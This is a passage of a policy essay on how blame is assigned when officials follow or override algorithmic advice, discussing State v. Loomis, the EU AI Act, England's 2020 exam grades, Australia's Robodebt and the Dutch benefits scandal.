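The Wisconsin Supreme Court took the opposite approach in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges after prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. The trial judge mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because the company kept its formula secret, so he couldn't challenge the scores.

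The court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges can't use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. A judge who considers a score must explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and the report containing the score must include written warnings about the tool's limits.

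Under this rule, only judges who rely on a score must give an extra explanation. In the model, c now applies to following the advice, and the threshold becomes (O − c) ÷ (O + F). With the same figures, the threshold falls from 60 to 50 percent, so the official again picks whichever option she thinks is more likely to be right.

The rule also makes the score a weaker excuse, because a judge who has stated that other factors justified the sentence can't easily blame the tool later. But critics can still cite a high score against a judge who was lenient, so judges still risk blame for overriding the tool.

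The rule is also easy to comply with on paper. The trial judge in Loomis's case later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Any judge can list several factors that support a sentence, and nobody can check whether the score was what persuaded her.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many tools that courts, employers and welfare agencies might use. Under Article 14, the overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), and "disregard, override or reverse the output". Article 26 requires organizations to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

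These provisions make overriding possible, but an agency could still require staff to justify each override in writing. Two other provisions place a burden on following the advice. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 86 lets people seriously affected by certain AI-based decisions demand an explanation of the system's role. The organization has to provide the explanation, though, so the official who followed the advice may never have to defend that choice personally.

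| Procedure | Burden on overriding | Burden on following |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail recommendations | Spoken reason | None |
| Allegheny "mandatory" screen-ins, 2016–18 | Documentation and review | None |
| Ohio family assessments | Reason and written account | None |
| *State v. Loomis* | None beyond the usual reasons for a sentence | Explain which other factors support the sentence |
| EU AI Act, remote identification | None | Two people confirm the match |

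A rule could also require officials to record their own view before they see the advice. This would add the same work whether or not they then overrode the advice, so it would not change the threshold for overriding. The record might also reduce blame for an override, as double reading did in the mock-jury experiment.

Allegheny's screeners have done something similar. In an early study by Chouldechova and colleagues, the screeners gave each report their own ratings for risk and safety, and their decisions followed these ratings more closely than the tool's score. The ratings would be better evidence of independent judgment if the screeners gave them before seeing the score.

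## Public failures: who was blamed when an algorithm was involved

Rules on overriding an algorithm apply to staff who handle one case at a time. Ministers and agency heads decide whether to use the algorithm, and if it fails they may have to answer for thousands of cases at once. In England, Australia and the Netherlands, such failures led to resignations, official inquiries or large payouts, so it is possible to trace who was blamed.

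In all three countries the algorithm decided or sorted cases in bulk. The aftermath shows how leaders try to shift blame for a system, but it is a poor guide to how the public would treat one judge who took advice about one defendant. These cases also can't be used to calculate how much the algorithm shielded ministers from blame, because nobody knows how much blame they would have received if staff had made the same mistakes by hand. Famous cases are also likely to overstate how often blaming a computer fails, because when the public accepts a government's excuse, there is probably no scandal to investigate.

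### England's exam grades

In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic. Teachers estimated the grade each pupil would have got and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used an algorithm to adjust the grades, largely to keep each school's results similar to those of earlier years. A strong pupil at a school with weak past results could get a lower grade than her teachers had estimated.

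The algorithm lowered almost 40 percent of grades, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour demand Gavin Williamson be held responsible for exam fiasco*. After a public outcry, the government abandoned the adjusted grades and used the teachers' estimates, which caused chaos in university admissions.

Prime Minister Boris Johnson had called the algorithm's grades "robust" and "dependable". On August 26 he told pupils at a Leicestershire school that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades (ITV News, *Boris Johnson sacks education mandarin and blames exam fiasco on ‘mutant algorithm’*, 2020).

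The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had directed Ofqual in March to keep the spread of grades similar to that of earlier years, although the word "mutant" implies that the algorithm had turned into something nobody intended. Teachers' estimates were much higher than earlier results, so any method that followed his direction would have lowered many grades. Ministers had therefore settled roughly how many pupils would lose out, and Ofqual's formula determined which ones. Kate Green, the opposition's education spokesperson, made a similar argument, saying that ministers had set out how they wanted the algorithm to work and had ignored weeks of warnings (Trendall, 2020, *Johnson blames 'mutant algorithm' for exams debacle*).

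Williamson conceded that the system was unfair but blamed Ofqual, which he insisted had repeatedly assured him of the algorithm's "robustness and fairness", according to The Conversation's *Gavin Williamson, Ofqual and the great A-level blame game*. This is a better defense than Johnson's, because a minister can reasonably rely on a specialist regulator to test a formula, but it doesn't cover the instruction about the spread of grades, which he gave himself. The same article argues that governments use algorithms to take the politics out of awkward choices, and that Ofqual's legal separation from the government made it, in theory, an ideal body to blame.

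Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned on August 25. The next day the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the top civil servant in the education department, would leave because the prime minister wanted "fresh official leadership" there, according to Times Higher Education's *Top DfE civil servant step down after English exams fiasco*. Williamson told the BBC that he had not forced Collier out (The Journal, 2020). He remained education secretary until September 2021.

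Two officials left within days, while the minister who had given Ofqual its instructions stayed for another year. This fits the Zurich delegation game, in which people punished a human delegate far more than the player who had passed the choice on. Once the government blamed the algorithm, attention moved to the people who had built it, including one who could resign.

This does not show that the algorithm protected Williamson. The opposition demanded that he be held responsible and called Collier a "fall guy" for the government. Prime ministers also keep unpopular ministers for other reasons, such as loyalty or fear of looking weak. If Ofqual had used a committee of examiners to lower the same grades, Collier might still have left her job and Williamson might still have kept his.

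### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a much simpler program to look for people who had received too much in benefits because they had reported too little income. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax data gave only a yearly total. The program divided that total by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to show that their report was right. If they couldn't, the government demanded money back.

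Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. The program spreads her $13,000 over the whole year, at $500 a fortnight, and counts $6,500 as undeclared income from her time on benefits. Unless she can find her old payslips, she has to repay benefits she was entitled to.

The program applied fixed rules that only a person could change, and it did not use artificial intelligence. Officials had considered AI but dropped the idea after government scientists doubted that the data were good enough, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*.

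Wilson and Brown, in *'Grossly disappointing'*, report that the Robodebt scheme recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, many of whom the government had falsely accused of owing money. They also link it to several suicides. One woman, Felicity de Somerville, had $11,500 taken from her bank account without warning, although she had agreed to a payment plan. In 2023 a Royal Commission, a powerful kind of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

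### Two verdicts on a minister who followed advice

Robodebt's program divided annual income by 26. Leaders can't easily blame a calculation that simple, and most of the argument over Robodebt has been about advice from people. It centers on Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces what Morrison was told. In February 2015 he signed a brief on an early version of the scheme that relied on averaging people's income. His department had advised that this would require a change in the law. In March he took the final proposal to the cabinet committee that approves spending. The proposal didn't mention averaging and stated that no change in the law was necessary. Mark Withnell, a senior official in the Department of Human Services, which was to run the scheme, had told Morrison's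 department that the revised version wouldn't use averaging, and had deleted the references to it.

Morrison followed wrong advice if the March proposal counts as the advice, but disregarded correct advice if the February brief does. Two official bodies reached opposite conclusions about him.

The Royal Commission thought he wasn't entitled to rely on the March document. He knew his department had wanted new legislation, but the document said the opposite without explaining why. The commissioner called asking for the reason an "obvious inquiry" and concluded that by not asking, he had allowed the cabinet to be misled. She cited the government's handbook for ministers, which expects them to take "full responsibility for the content, quality, and accuracy of advice" they bring to cabinet.

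In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared Morrison. It found that departments often disagreed about a proposal at first and later settled their differences, so a change of position was no cause for alarm. Ministers treated the final version as a guarantee from the heads of the departments. Morrison was not a lawyer, and the scheme was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio. The committee considered these and many others during about six weeks of long meetings.

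The two bodies also disagreed about what would have happened if Morrison had asked. The Royal Commission thought that Serena Wilson, a senior official in his department, would have told him that the other department had apparently dropped averaging, and that he would then have learned the proposal was not what he thought it was. The anti-corruption investigators found that the officials advising Wilson had by then accepted averaging as lawful, because staff had long used it as a last resort when they couldn't find better evidence. The investigators thought Morrison would probably have received a reassuring answer and could reasonably have accepted it.

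The two bodies disagreed partly because they had to answer different questions. The Royal Commission asked whether a minister had done his job, and the anti-corruption body asked whether he had been dishonest. The anti-corruption body accepted that ministers answer to cabinet for their departments' failures even when they aren't personally at fault. But besides clearing him of dishonesty, it rejected the claim that he should have realized the proposal was misleading, which contradicts the Royal Commission's finding.

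Their arguments match the two views of advice found in the survey experiments. The Royal Commission held Morrison to the standard that respondents applied to the judge, whose job was to weigh recommendations critically. The investigators excused him because nobody could have checked so many proposals in so little time. If workload is a good excuse, it should be an even better one for a call screener or an overloaded prosecutor, who have far fewer staff than a minister.

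Morrison had apologized for the scheme as prime minister in June 2020, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). After the 2026 findings, he expressed sympathy for the victims and attributed the failures to his officials. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), he wrote that he had "relied upon, and followed" the advice he received, and that the advice was wrong. He also accused the Labor government, which had set up the Royal Commission after defeating his government in 2022, of promoting a false political narrative.

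His opponents had their own reasons to blame him. When the new government agreed to pay more compensation, Rowland, one of its ministers, blamed the "heartless and disastrous policies" of the former government (*Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*).

### Who paid for Robodebt

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Morrison's department in 2015. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, during his investigation of the scheme in 2017. The Ombudsman then concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it resumed and ran until the government's senior lawyer advised otherwise in September 2019. Both officials had retired by 2026. The commission didn't refer them to prosecutors, because much of the evidence, including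 key admissions, was inadmissible in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four, including Morrison.

The public paid the compensation. People affected by the robodebt scheme received about $112 million in 2022, and in June 2026 a court approved another $475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people will share the $475 million, an average of $3,800 each. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

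Bernard Murphy, the judge in the original court case, explained why the government could be liable while no individual was. He thought that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he found little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful.

The investigators also found unusually direct evidence of an official's fear of blame. In 2017 the Department of Human Services hired the consulting firm PwC to help fix the scheme's problems, but PwC never delivered a final report. The investigators concluded that Golightly, the senior official who supervised the work, had more likely than not told PwC that it didn't have to deliver one. They described her as "obsessively concerned" about being criticized for her part in mismanaging the scheme.

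The models of deference leave out this way of avoiding blame because they assume that the advice exists and that the official must follow or override it. But an official can be penalized for overriding advice only if others can find it afterwards. An official who expects an unwelcome report can avoid the penalty by stopping the report before it is finished.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended closing off some of these ways of avoiding blame. It said that proposals to cabinet should state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on the point, and that departments should publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that outside experts could examine them. By February 2026 the government had implemented the recommendations about cabinet proposals. A minister who ignores a legal warning will now find it harder to say that he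 never saw it, but he will have a better excuse than Morrison had if the attached advice is wrong.

### The Dutch benefits scandal

The whole Dutch cabinet resigned after the tax authority had spent several years wrongly accusing tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The authority ordered many of them to repay everything they had received, often because of minor errors in their paperwork. It used a risk model to choose which applications staff should check, and the model treated not being Dutch as a sign of risk.

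The tax official who checked a flagged family was closer to someone taking advice than anyone in the English or Australian cases, because she examined the application herself after the model's warning. The model was used only to select families for examination. The penalties came from the authorities' strict reading of the law, so a family selected unfairly could lose tens of thousands of euros over a missing document.

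In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry found that the government had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticized ministers, the tax authority, parliament for its part in making the law, and judges for upholding the harsh reading of it. Prime Minister Mark Rutte and his cabinet resigned on January 15, 2021.

Blaming the algorithm would have been difficult, since so many people had known about the harsh penalties. But the collective resignation did Rutte little political harm. An election was already due in March, his party came first, and he led the next government too. A cabinet that resigns together also avoids deciding which of its members was most at fault.

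### Dutch civil servants after the scandal

The scandal may have changed how Dutch officials treat algorithmic advice. Researchers had already run two experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. They found no evidence of automation bias in either experiment.

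In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people often stereotype negatively. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. They call this selective adherence, which means following advice only where it fits a stereotype. This is a risk wherever officials can override a tool, because they may override it to help some people and not others.

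Shortly after the benefits scandal, the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants and this time found no selective adherence. They infer that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination and of bias in algorithms.

That is plausible, but nobody had tested civil servants before the scandal, so they may always have differed from the participants in the earlier experiments, for instance because their training emphasizes equal treatment. After months of news coverage, they may also have guessed what the experiment was about and answered carefully.

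Fear of blame would predict the same result. Once a cabinet has resigned over discrimination, an official can expect more blame for following an unfair prediction about a minority teacher, so F rises and the official has less reason to defer. But no real teacher's job depended on the answers, and participants would not have had to defend them. The experiment therefore fits greater awareness better than fear of blame, unless officials had become so cautious at work that they were also cautious in a survey.

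### Blame for going against a tool

After Darrell Brooks drove through the Waukesha parade, critics accused the Milwaukee prosecutors' office of ignoring a tool when it made its earlier bail request for him. This is the reverse of the other failures, and the prosecutors could hardly blame the tool, since its warning had been right.

The legislators who wanted the governor to remove the district attorney, John Chisholm, had a much simpler case to make than Robodebt's critics, who needed years of hearings and hundreds of thousands of documents to establish who had known what. The legislators could contrast a single high-risk rating with a single low bail request.

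Even so, the assessment may have added little to the blame. Brooks already faced a charge of running over his child's mother with a car, so the bail would have looked far too low even if Milwaukee had never used a risk tool. Chisholm also stayed in office until January 2025, after choosing not to run again. As with the ministers, nobody can compare his treatment with that of a prosecutor who made the same request without an assessment.
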